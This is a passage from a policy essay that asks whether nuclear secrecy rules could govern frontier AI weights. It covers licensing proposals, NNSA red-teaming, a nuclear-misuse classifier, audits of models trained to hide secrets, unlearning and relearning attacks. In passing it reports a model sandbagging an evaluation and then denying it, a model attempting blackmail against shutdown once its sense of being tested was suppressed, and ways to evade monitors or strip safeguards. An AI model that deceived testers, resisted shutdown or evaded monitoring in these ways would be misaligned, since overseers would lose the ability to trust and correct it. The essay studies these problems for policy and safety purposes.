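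He also argues that restricting access to weights doesn't address the real weakness. Researchers removed the safeguards from one of OpenAI's closed models by training it further on ten examples through the company's own service, for less than 20 cents. But the developer of a hosted model can respond to this, unlike the developer of a published one. Gomes accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities. He objects to restrictions that offer people no supervised alternative.

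### Licensing deployment by statute

Many people who reject the weapons-code model still want the government to be able to stop a dangerous release. Two days before the order, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed giving the government that power. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described the idea as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Outside experts would test each frontier model for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds a requirement for strong security and fines tied to a company's global revenue.

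This approach keeps the best-supported part of the weapons-code regime, the principle that a company should not make the final decision on a release that nobody can undo. It drops nearly everything else. Staff would not need clearances, the government would not claim to own anything, and the public could use any model that passed.

Opponents suspect the proposal would suit Anthropic, since a large company can bear the cost of compliance more easily than a small one. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, accepts that a model can be both a weapon and a commercial product. But he doubts that any single licensing body could deal with every risk from such a general technology, and he thinks the job would give it too much power. He would rather have private organisations check developers' safety claims. Amodei would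 limit the blocking power to the four named risks, which partly answers Ball's objection, and he wants protection against political favouritism.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a weaker version, in which CAISI must evaluate each model before release but cannot block it. Developers may go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline, so the rule constrains them only as far as CAISI has the staff to keep up.

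Even some opponents of licensing want Congress to act. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* rejects a licensing agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration but calls for a statute with clear standards, run by civilian officials. Rozenshtein likewise argues that Congress must write the rules if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off. A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, came in July, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), it would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. It would also let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The department's orders would apply to particular systems, whereas the Restricted Data rules cover a whole subject from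 the start.

### Controlling particular models or capabilities

A government could also restrict some models and leave most alone. The United States came closest to controlling weights as a class in January 2025, when the Biden administration put closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations under export control. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect. The rule's threshold was based on how much computing went into a model, regardless of what the model could do. The order of June 2026 instead named two models.

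Rozenshtein separates three things that such an order might restrict: the weights, the dangerous answers a model can give, and any use of the model. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* discusses the second. Of the three, controlling answers is the most like classifying weapons information, because in both cases officials judge a piece of information by its subject and likely use. The model could stay on sale as long as it withheld those answers. But this approach relies entirely on the developer's filters, which someone who stole the weights could remove.

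The White House has since been working on a review of models' cyber capabilities before release. Tech Brew reports that it is voluntary and covers only closed, "state-of-the-art" models. Tech Policy Press objects to leaving out open models, and gives the example of Meta, whose closed Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a test. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, which the review would not cover under the reported terms. Anyone who worries mainly about irreversible mistakes has more reason to review open models than closed ones.

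Gomes would put the controls in the chips. Large training runs would leave a signed record, and chips would have to check in periodically or lose some of their abilities. He borrows this from a different part of nuclear policy, the international inspections that account for uranium and plutonium. His proposal would track chips closely, as inspectors track those materials, but it gives up on keeping the weights secret. Chips already in use would stay outside the system for years.

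### Releasing weights after independent tests

The remaining proposals concern when a company may publish weights. NTIA recommended that the government set criteria for which models need testing before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) goes further, allowing open release only where there is credible evidence that developers can reduce the risks effectively. That resembles the rule for Restricted Data, which stays closed until someone with authority opens it. But the weights would not be a state secret in the meantime, and the company could go on selling access to the model.

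The Manhattan Institute's proposal of October 2026 starts from the opposite presumption. AI companies want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. To get it, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The evaluation is rather like a declassification review, but companies that accept the exemption are expected to publish. The proposal's purpose is as much commercial as protective. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones.

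The institute admits that its target is narrow. The published models must be good enough to beat the Chinese ones, safe enough to release, and of little use to anyone copying the company's best work. The target will probably narrow further as Chinese open models approach the frontier, because an American model that beats them will have more of the dangerous abilities of frontier models.

Amodei also wants the decision to be based on tests. In a July post quoted in a press release from AE Studio (2026), an AI company that works with Anthropic, he wrote that whether open models are riskier "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". An industry statement, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are published but opposes a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

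Few developers currently do the testing that conditional release would require. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They checked each family against evaluation practices they had designed for models that anyone can download and alter. One family met all of these practices, and most met none.

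## Whether anyone can tell what weapons knowledge the weights contain

People who propose testing models before release assume that testers can find out what knowledge the weights contain. The critics' first claim puts that assumption in doubt for nuclear weapons. If nobody can read the weapons knowledge directly from a file of weights, officials may have no way to apply the classification rules to that file.

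### The same reviewer with a code and with weights

A trained classification officer can review a program from a weapons laboratory by checking each file against her classification guide. In a table of material properties, she checks whether the guide treats the temperatures and densities as secret. In an input deck, she checks whether the materials and dimensions describe a nuclear explosive. In source code, she reads the equations and the programmers' comments, and asks whether designers wrote or used the program for weapons work. She marks each file, and a colleague who disagrees can check the same lines.

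Now suppose she receives the weights of a language model. The file contains perhaps hundreds of billions of numbers, arranged in tables. Labels show where each table belongs in the architecture, such as the tenth layer, but no label names a subject. Under her guide, detailed weapon designs are still secret, but she has nothing to compare with the guide because she cannot find a line that states a design, or the place where a design would be if the model had learned one.

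She can still run the model and classify its answers, which are ordinary text, but she may miss knowledge that her questions don't bring out.

### How the knowledge is spread

The weights contain no passage to read because training repeatedly adjusts the same weights for texts on every subject. What the model learns about metallurgy is stored as small changes to many numbers, which also help it write recipes and translate French.

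A second kind of spreading appears when the model runs. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it on. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, usually think of a concept as a pattern across the whole list. If h is the list, then roughly

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ

where each v is the pattern for one concept and each a is how strongly that concept is active. Only a few concepts are active at once, so a model can use far more patterns than there are numbers in the list, as long as the patterns overlap only slightly. A list of two numbers has room for just two directions at right angles, but for three or more that point well apart.

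This is called the superposition hypothesis, and Gurnee and colleagues (2026) use it to interpret their results in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. If it is right, each number helps represent many concepts, so looking at a single number reveals almost nothing. The activations also exist only while the model is processing input, so an officer who wants to find a concept this way has to get the model to use it first.

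### What questioning a model can show

If a model's reply to a cleared physicist contains a real secret, the weights can produce that secret, unless the question left so few options that the model could have guessed. The model might have memorised the information or derived it from open physics. Which of these happened may make no legal difference, since the government reads the born-secret doctrine as covering data no matter who produces them.

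A test that draws out no weapons knowledge proves much less than one that does. Elicitation, the testers' term for trying to draw out everything a model can do, often fails for ordinary reasons. The tester may have phrased the question badly, or the model's safeguards may have produced a refusal that different wording would have avoided.

The model may also perform below its ability. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) cites a documented case in which OpenAI's o3 strategically underperformed on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it. Gurnee and colleagues found that recognising a test can change what a model does. They gave Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, and in 71% of them its written reasoning identified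 the scenario as a test. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", that share fell to 3% and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still declined in most of the altered runs, usually on ethical grounds. The experiment concerned behaviour rather than knowledge, but a model might also recognise a nuclear examination as a test.

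More testing helps, though more slowly than one might expect. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that testers send a model 3,000 prompts, drawn independently and at random from those it will meet in use, and that none of the answers reveals a secret. If the true chance of a failure on each prompt is p, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails on at most about 0.1% of prompts. Over 100 million similar prompts, that still allows up to 100,000 failures. They would need about 300 million prompts without a failure to lower the limit to one expected failure in 100 million.

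Someone also has to judge the answers. At five minutes each, 3,000 answers would take a specialist with a security clearance 250 hours. An automated grader would be faster, but to recognise secrets it would probably have to contain them, and it would then need protection too.

The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the sample, and a spy's prompts would not be typical. Expert testers search for the worst case, so they find failures that random sampling would miss. But when they find none, they cannot calculate a limit, because nobody knows how their attempts compare with the next attacker's. The limit is even less informative for stolen weights, because the thief can train the model further.

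### The National Nuclear Security Administration and Anthropic

The most developed attempt to question a commercial model about nuclear weapons began in April 2024, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the US weapons laboratories, started testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment. Its staff looked for ways that people might use the model to develop nuclear weapons, a kind of adversarial testing called red-teaming. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, which broke the story that November, reported that Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used in such an environment before. The pilot had by then moved on to a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was due to run until February 2025.

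The NNSA's staff, unlike a company's own testers, could compare the model's answers with real designs. Anthropic did not disclose what they found because the tests were sensitive, but it told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations. The public therefore learned that the government had seriously tested a model, but not whether the model contained dangerous knowledge.

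In August 2025 the partners announced a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories, for monitoring conversations. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) said its purpose was to distinguish a scientist who asks about reactors from a spy who wants weapons secrets. According to Anthropic, the NNSA drew on its red-teaming to list indicators that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's staff used the list to build the classifier.

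To check the classifier, they used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some benign, and ran them through it. The NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that there were more than 300 artificial prompts and that Anthropic had avoided using real conversations to protect its users' privacy.

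In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. With no false alarms, every error was a missed weapons query, so misses made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the weapons queries. The weapons queries must have been about 73% of the test (0.038 ÷ 0.052). If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were benign. As in the sampling example, no false alarms in 80 tries is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%.

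Anthropic took the result to suggest that the system would not flag legitimate discussions, but the classifier did flag some once it was running on a share of real traffic. News from the Middle East had led people to talk about nuclear weapons, and the classifier misclassified some of these conversations as misuse. A second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic described the performance on real traffic as good but published no error rates for it.

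Misses matter more than false alarms here, and the test probably understates them. Anthropic described the artificial prompts as clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges. An expert with something to hide would avoid clear examples, and could spread a project over many innocent-looking questions. Anthropic also based the prompts on examples from the NNSA, which had written the indicators too. The test could therefore measure how well the classifier had learned what the agency chose to share, but not how often people would find approaches missing from the indicators and examples.

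Secrecy makes this hard to fix. The NNSA had to write the list at a classification level it could share with Anthropic, so the classifier reflects only the part of the agency's knowledge that the company was allowed to see. If the classifier passes a conversation that touches on something outside that part, an NNSA reviewer might notice, but correcting the label would reveal to Anthropic that the subject matters. Officials already treat the usefulness of an open program for weapon design as a secret, and confirming that a model's answer is right would reveal something similar. The artificial prompts let the two sides check only the shared indicators.

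The accuracy figure measures how well a separate classifier sorts conversations, not what Claude's weights contain. In effect, the partners wrote a short classification guide and applied it to text, which is the form of review that already works. Someone who stole the weights would not get the classifier with them.

### Looking for planted secrets

Interpretability can avoid some of these problems because it does not rely entirely on a model's outputs. Researchers usually test their methods on models in which they have planted something to find, so they can check the result.

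Cywiński and colleagues trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a single word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Another followed instructions hidden in a simple code, and the third answered as if it knew whether the user was a man or a woman. A smaller model, acting as auditor, tried to work out the secret. It had a rough description of what to look for, and in the third case it only had to choose between two options.

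The best method was for the auditor to write the opening words of the model's reply, such as an announcement that the secret was about to follow, and let the model finish. It needed no access to the model's internals. This method and a related one, in which the model writes the user's next message, succeeded more than 90% of the time with the hidden instructions and the user's sex. When the auditor demanded the secret word outright, nearly every method failed, although asking for it in another language helped.

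The researchers also read the activations, for instance by translating them into the words the model was likely to produce next. This improved the auditor's guesses in most cases but worked less well than writing the start of the model's reply for it. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so the activations contain nothing about it to read. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons might do the same.

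In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, planting behaviours instead of facts. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden tendencies, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models but did worse overall than the best methods of questioning. One of these tools, meant to make the model more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%.

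Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. When they trained a model on documents describing its behaviour, the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. When they used demonstrations and then trained the model hard against confessing, the benefit largely disappeared. This is mildly encouraging for nuclear review, since a model would pick up most weapons knowledge from documents. But Sheshadri and colleagues generated 40,000 documents about each behaviour, whereas the relevant material in ordinary training data would be scattered among trillions of tokens on other subjects.

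### Tools that put activations into words

Some newer methods turn a model's activations directly into text. The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May 2026, uses two language models. The first describes a set of activations h in ordinary words. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations, producing an estimate ĥ. Training reduces the error

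‖h − ĥ‖²

so the description has to carry real information about what was going on inside the model.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether these descriptions reveal things that a model cannot report. They gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, pieces of writing and asked for the author's age group, the historical period or the author's native language, using 32 different wordings. They then asked it again, giving it descriptions of its own activations in place of the text. It did better from the descriptions with almost every wording. So even a cooperative model can hold information that it doesn't state when asked, which is a further reason not to conclude that a model lacks knowledge because it doesn't state it. Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, did much better from the text alone. The gap between what a model holds and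 what it can report may therefore be smaller in frontier models, at least for information of this kind.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the descriptions also make verifiably false claims about the input, at a rate that does not fall as training continues. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the problem substantially by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones during a short final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that some kinds of useful information faded with longer training even as the reconstruction error kept falling, because training rewards whatever helps rebuild the activations, which may not be what an auditor needs. The method also takes too much computation to apply to every token of a long conversation.

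Activation oracles are models that answer questions about another model's activations. Training one to specialize in nuclear subjects might not work. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that training an oracle on activations from a secret-keeping model can leave it unable to detect the concept it should detect. An agency could miss this failure if it tested the oracle only on other subjects.

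Gurnee and colleagues took a different route in July 2026, with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. They measured how a slight change in the activations at a middle layer shifts those at the final layer, for the current token and all later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J. For any new activations h, the lens computes

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's table for turning final activations into scores for each possible token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activations make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

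The lens often shows words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport, "Soccer" was near the top of the lens's list before the model replied. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They also tried the lens on a model that other researchers had trained to cater to the biases of its scoring system while hiding this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readings even on unrelated questions, but never in those of a comparison model without the hidden aim.

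The main limit on using the lens to search for weapons knowledge is that it shows what is active at a given moment, not everything the weights hold. The patterns it can read accounted for at most 10% of the variation in activations at any layer. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six were visible at a time. Some knowledge never appeared even while the model was using it. For example, when asked to continue a passage set in the past, the model chose suitable words, but "past" appeared in the readings only when it was explicitly asked when the events took place.

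The lens also names single tokens without showing how they fit together. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a reading that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" but not how the three are related. An input deck mostly specifies relations of this sort, such as which material goes where and in what dimensions. An officer might learn from a list of words that weapons concepts were active in a model, but she could not tell whether the model had the details right.

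### From planted secrets to real ones

In these experiments, the researchers knew the answer in advance and could count how often a method found it. In a search for real weapons knowledge, nobody would know how many secrets there were, so reviewers who found five could not tell whether they had found most of them or hardly any.

Planted secrets are also small and recent, so a word or a tendency added in a short final round of training may stand out from everything else in a model. Cywiński and colleagues had this problem in an earlier version of their work. The fine-tuning data for two of their models dealt only with the secret, which made reading the activations look unrealistically effective on the secret-word model. They corrected this by adding at least ten times as much unrelated material. They warn that secrets that arise naturally over long training may be more spread out and harder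 to find.

Weapons knowledge also has a different structure, because a model could contain many separate published facts and become dangerous only by combining them correctly. An auditor looking for a hidden item might find nothing, since the model would produce the sensitive part only when given the right problem. No published audit success rate covers this case.

### A difference of kind or of degree

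Supporters of the precedent can reply that nobody audits a large weapons code in full either. A typical code at Livermore has up to a million lines, not counting shared libraries. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 2,800 hours to read a million lines, well over a working year. Since the laboratories had not systematically documented their codes, a reviewer might be unable to tell whether a programmer took a constant from a textbook or fitted it to a nuclear test, and for that line she would be not much better off than with a model weight.

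The reply is correct about full audits, but the reviewer can make steady progress through the code in a way she can't with weights. She can find the equation that uses the constant, work out what quantity it stands for and perhaps ask the people who maintain the program, and each month of work covers more of the code. She would learn nothing from another month of reading the numbers in a weights file. Another month of questioning the model would produce more answers, but she would never reach a point at which she had covered the file.

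Officials can classify a code without a full audit, however, based on its origin and purpose, and a single secret item can be enough. One of Lee's archives counted as Secret as a whole although ten of its 12 files were unclassified. By the same logic, one answer containing a real secret would be grounds for treating a model's weights as secret. Officials might decline to do so despite that evidence, because their guidance leaves publicly available programs unclassified even when they prove useful for weapon design. When officials decide whether to classify a file, codes and weights differ only in degree.

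The difference is one of kind when the decision is whether to release a model. An officer can read the ten unclassified files in Lee's archive, confirm that they contain nothing secret and separate them from the other two. No existing test or interpretability tool would let her confirm the same about a set of weights. If applied strictly, rules that keep information closed until an authorised person clears it would therefore leave every capable model under suspicion with no way to clear it, including models that contain nothing of military value. This makes the critics' first claim a weak objection to restricting a model that has already revealed a secret, but a much stronger objection to applying the rules for Restricted Data to frontier models as a class.

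Evidence about origin might help with the models in between. The closest thing weights have to an origin is their training text, which an officer can read.

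## Whether weapons knowledge can be removed or kept apart

An officer who finds a secret input deck among the files of a weapons code can remove it. The program still runs with another deck, and the remaining files do not contain the dimensions the removed deck listed. The source code may be secret too, but it is in separate files, which she can also remove.

The critics' second claim is that weapons knowledge can't be cleanly separated from the rest of a model's weights. Training adjusts the same numbers for texts on every subject, though researchers have made progress on this problem. Even if each subject were stored separately, weapons work and civilian work would still need some of the same knowledge. A hospital physicist who calculates the shielding for a treatment room needs physics and programming that a weapon designer also needs, so a developer who removes that ability removes it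 for both.

Several methods try to separate weapons knowledge from the rest of a model's weights, as if it were in its own file. How closely this resembles removing an input deck from a weapons code depends on how much harmless ability the model loses and how easily someone who holds the weights can restore the knowledge.

### Leaving the subject out of the training text

The most direct method is data filtering, in which a developer removes documents on a dangerous subject before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried it on biology. They had a language model list telltale terms from 24,453 documents on subjects close to biological weapons, then flagged any training document containing at least two of them. Their stricter filter removed every flagged document, between 8% and 9% of the total. A milder version sent flagged documents from the last stage of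 training to a small classifier, which restored many harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and tested them on part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is close to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. In the harder version of the test, where models could not compare the answers side by side, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

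O'Brien and colleagues retrained the filtered models on biothreat text to imitate someone who had obtained the weights. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. That is still not much training in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, and the researchers concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect an attacker to find it harder to get good training text than to run the training. The documents and questions in WMDP, which are only stand-ins for the dangerous material, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

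Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents that a classifier judged harmful in connection with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions testing harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would have scored 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points). Tests of general knowledge, programming and prose showed no significant drop. The unfiltered model was not far above guessing, so there was little knowledge to remove. The paper gives no separate result for nuclear questions.

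The researchers also had trouble recognising harmful text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted their artificial test documents slightly better than the small classifier did. But when they added Claude to the filter as a second step, a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than one trained with no filter at all. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A nuclear filter would probably have the same problem, and few people could check it, because the best examples of what to remove are secret.

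Dangerous information may also appear in a short passage of an otherwise ordinary document. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026) cite this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* as a reason to filter individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, a closely related field. Their software either ignored medical tokens when adjusting the model's weights or hid them from the model altogether.

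Researchers trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. When they hid the medical tokens, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss on other subjects, including biology. This is good evidence that a filter can separate two neighbouring subjects when someone can say which words belong to which.

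Outsiders seldom learn what companies filter out of their training text. Stella Biderman, a co-author of the *Deep Ignorance* study, told Fortune (2025) that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources for such filtering but avoid revealing details of their training, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright risks. OpenAI has said that it filtered the training text of its open-weight model for harmful content, and especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. A classification officer could judge a model by its training text only if the developer let her see it.

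### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Unlearning is much cheaper than training a new model on filtered text, because it starts with a model that already exists. One common method trains the model further to minimise

loss = L(ordinary text) − L(dangerous text)

so that it keeps predicting ordinary text well and becomes worse at predicting dangerous text. Another method scrambles the model's activations when it reads about the dangerous subject. With either method the model soon answers questions on the subject badly, but it may still hold the knowledge.

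Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave a definition that separates knowledge a model has lost from knowledge it has stopped using. Suppose a model knows that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 and not in 1949. If unlearning has really removed the fact, the weights should be no different, apart from chance variation, from those the model would have had if the true year were 1949. If Y is the answer and U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, the condition is

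I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another.

To measure how much knowledge stays in a model's weights after unlearning, researchers made a model unlearn five groups of facts and then retrained it on four of them. They chose facts that were as independent as possible, so that learning the four groups would not teach the model the fifth. Accuracy on the fifth group still returned to at least 88% of its original level with every unlearning method they tested, so most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights. This suggests that someone who knows part of a weapons subject could retrain a model on that part to recover the rest.

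Later tests have mostly agreed. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that several well-known unlearning methods all failed to prevent recovery once the attacker had tried enough retraining settings. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that, after a standard unlearning method, a model with seven billion weights scored 26% on WMDP's biology questions, about what guessing would produce. Three passes of retraining raised the score to 51%, and retraining on 60 samples of biothreat text raised it to 63%. Sixty samples are too few to teach the subject afresh, so most of that knowledge was probably still in the weights.

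Newer methods do better. *Model Immunization* proposes one that left accuracy at 36% after the same 60 samples. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports that adding a further technique to existing ones reduces recovery on biology and cybersecurity questions. But 60 samples is a far weaker attack than the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used, and a state that had stolen a frontier model's weights would use more than 60.

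### Teaching a fresh model from the old one's answers

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found a way to make removal last. They began with two small models, one trained on English and Korean and the other on English alone. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were nearly indistinguishable. When they then taught both models Korean, the originally bilingual model learned much faster, a difference that testing only the models' answers beforehand would not have revealed.

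They also trained a third model, which started from random weights, on the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did, because it had picked up English from the outputs but not the hidden Korean. Companies suspect rivals of using this technique, called distillation, to copy their models, but here it was used to remove hidden knowledge.

In practice a developer would unlearn the dangerous subject first and then distil the result into a fresh model. Because that means training a whole new model, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one only partly:

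θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

Here N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights). The researchers then repaired the damaged model by training it on the outputs of the undamaged one. The more damage they did, the harder the knowledge was to bring back and the longer the repair took. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered text while using 60–80% of the computing power and needing labels on only 0.01% of the training text.

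The method reduced harmless abilities more in a more realistic test. When Lee and colleagues tried to remove biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, its score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average. They think they had repaired the model too briefly, using text amounting to 0.015% of what Google had used to train it. For a frontier model, 60–80% of the original computing power would be most of a second training run. A developer that already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one could add the unlearning step at little extra cost, but it would still have the large model with the knowledge in it.

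### Confining a subject to chosen weights

Another approach builds the seam during training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, describe a method from Anthropic's fellowship programme called selective gradient masking. Before training starts, the researchers reserve a small share of the weights for the dangerous subject. When the model reads a document labelled as belonging to that subject, the software adjusts only the reserved weights:

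new θ_reserved = θ_reserved − η × (∂L/∂θ_reserved)

new θ_general = θ_general

The software switches off the reserved weights during training on some of the text labelled as ordinary, so that the model learns to work without them. Training on the rest of the text adjusts all the weights. At the end, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero, which is the closest equivalent in a model to deleting a file.

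Researchers tested masking on a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. Bringing the masked model's knowledge of biology back to the level of an ordinary model took 350 steps of retraining, compared with 50 after a standard unlearning method. It also took 350 steps for a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. Masking required about 5 or 6% more computing to reach the same general knowledge.

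The method also works when some of the text is unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories and left 144 million tokens of the Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Once labelled examples have made the reserved weights good at Spanish, unlabelled Spanish mostly changes those weights too. A data filter doesn't provide this protection, because the model learns from whatever the filter misses.

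Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once, and one of them was nuclear physics. They added a small removable module for each subject to every layer of the model, so that part of the layer's output became

E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + …

where h is the input, E₁ is the general part, the other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 if that module is switched on and 0 if it is off. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module and only sometimes the general part. The nuclear module learned from open physics papers and the Department of Energy's public research repository. The other modules covered virology, cybersecurity and Lisp, a rarely used programming language.

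With a module switched off, a model of 800 million weights was about as poor at that subject as a model trained on filtered text, and about as hard to retrain on it. It performed nearly as well as an ordinary model on general text. A single training run covered every combination of subjects, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each combination. When the researchers labelled only half the training text, the model without the modules predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model that was 60% of the way through training. For a filtered model, the figure was 85%. These figures never come close to zero, probably because predicting a specialist paper depends heavily on general skill with language.

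Switching a module off protects a hosted model only while the developer keeps control of the whole file. A thief who copied the file would get the modules too and could turn them back on. A developer that published the weights would have to delete the modules first, as Roland and colleagues suggest.

### What the experiments say about nuclear knowledge

Almost all of this evidence comes from biology, medicine or harmless stand-ins such as Korean, and from models far smaller than frontier models. Roland and colleagues' work comes closest to nuclear weapons, but their main figures are averages over four subjects. They also measured how well a model predicts the text of physics papers, not whether it can help someone design anything. They had not tested what happens when a developer then trains such a model to follow instructions, as every commercial developer does.

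Their module also doesn't follow the classification rules, because it removes nuclear physics as a subject, including the large open part that a reactor engineer or a medical physicist needs. A module that followed the official line between open and secret physics would need training text labeled by that line, and only people with clearances could label it well. The labels would show which open papers matter to a weapon designer, and officials keep that kind of information secret.

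Filtering also has a different task in the nuclear case than in biology. Much of what worries biologists is in published papers, which a filter can remove from the training text. The details of nuclear weapons have been secret since 1946, so classification has in effect already filtered the public record. Apart from leaks, a commercial model's training text should contain few of the real secrets. A filter could still remove the open material closest to those secrets, but much of it has peaceful uses.

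O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well for precise facts found in a small share of documents, and poorly for general tendencies such as rudeness. Weapons work requires both precise facts and broad skill. Removing the few reports that contain a particular measurement may keep it out of a model's training data. But the model's ability to solve physics equations and write a working simulation comes from millions of ordinary documents, and no filter could remove that ability without ruining the product. Chen and colleagues saw a mild form of this trade-off in their own field, where most of the damage from an aggressive filter was to ordinary chemistry and biology.

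The nuclear case is easier in one respect, because an attacker who wants to retrain a filtered model needs good text on the missing subject, and a few countries keep the best nuclear text secret. A terrorist group would struggle to get it. A country with nuclear weapons has its own text but would gain little from restoring the knowledge filtered out of the model. The hard case is a country partway to a weapon, which would have some of the text and could benefit from the knowledge it still lacks.

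### What a model can look up or work out

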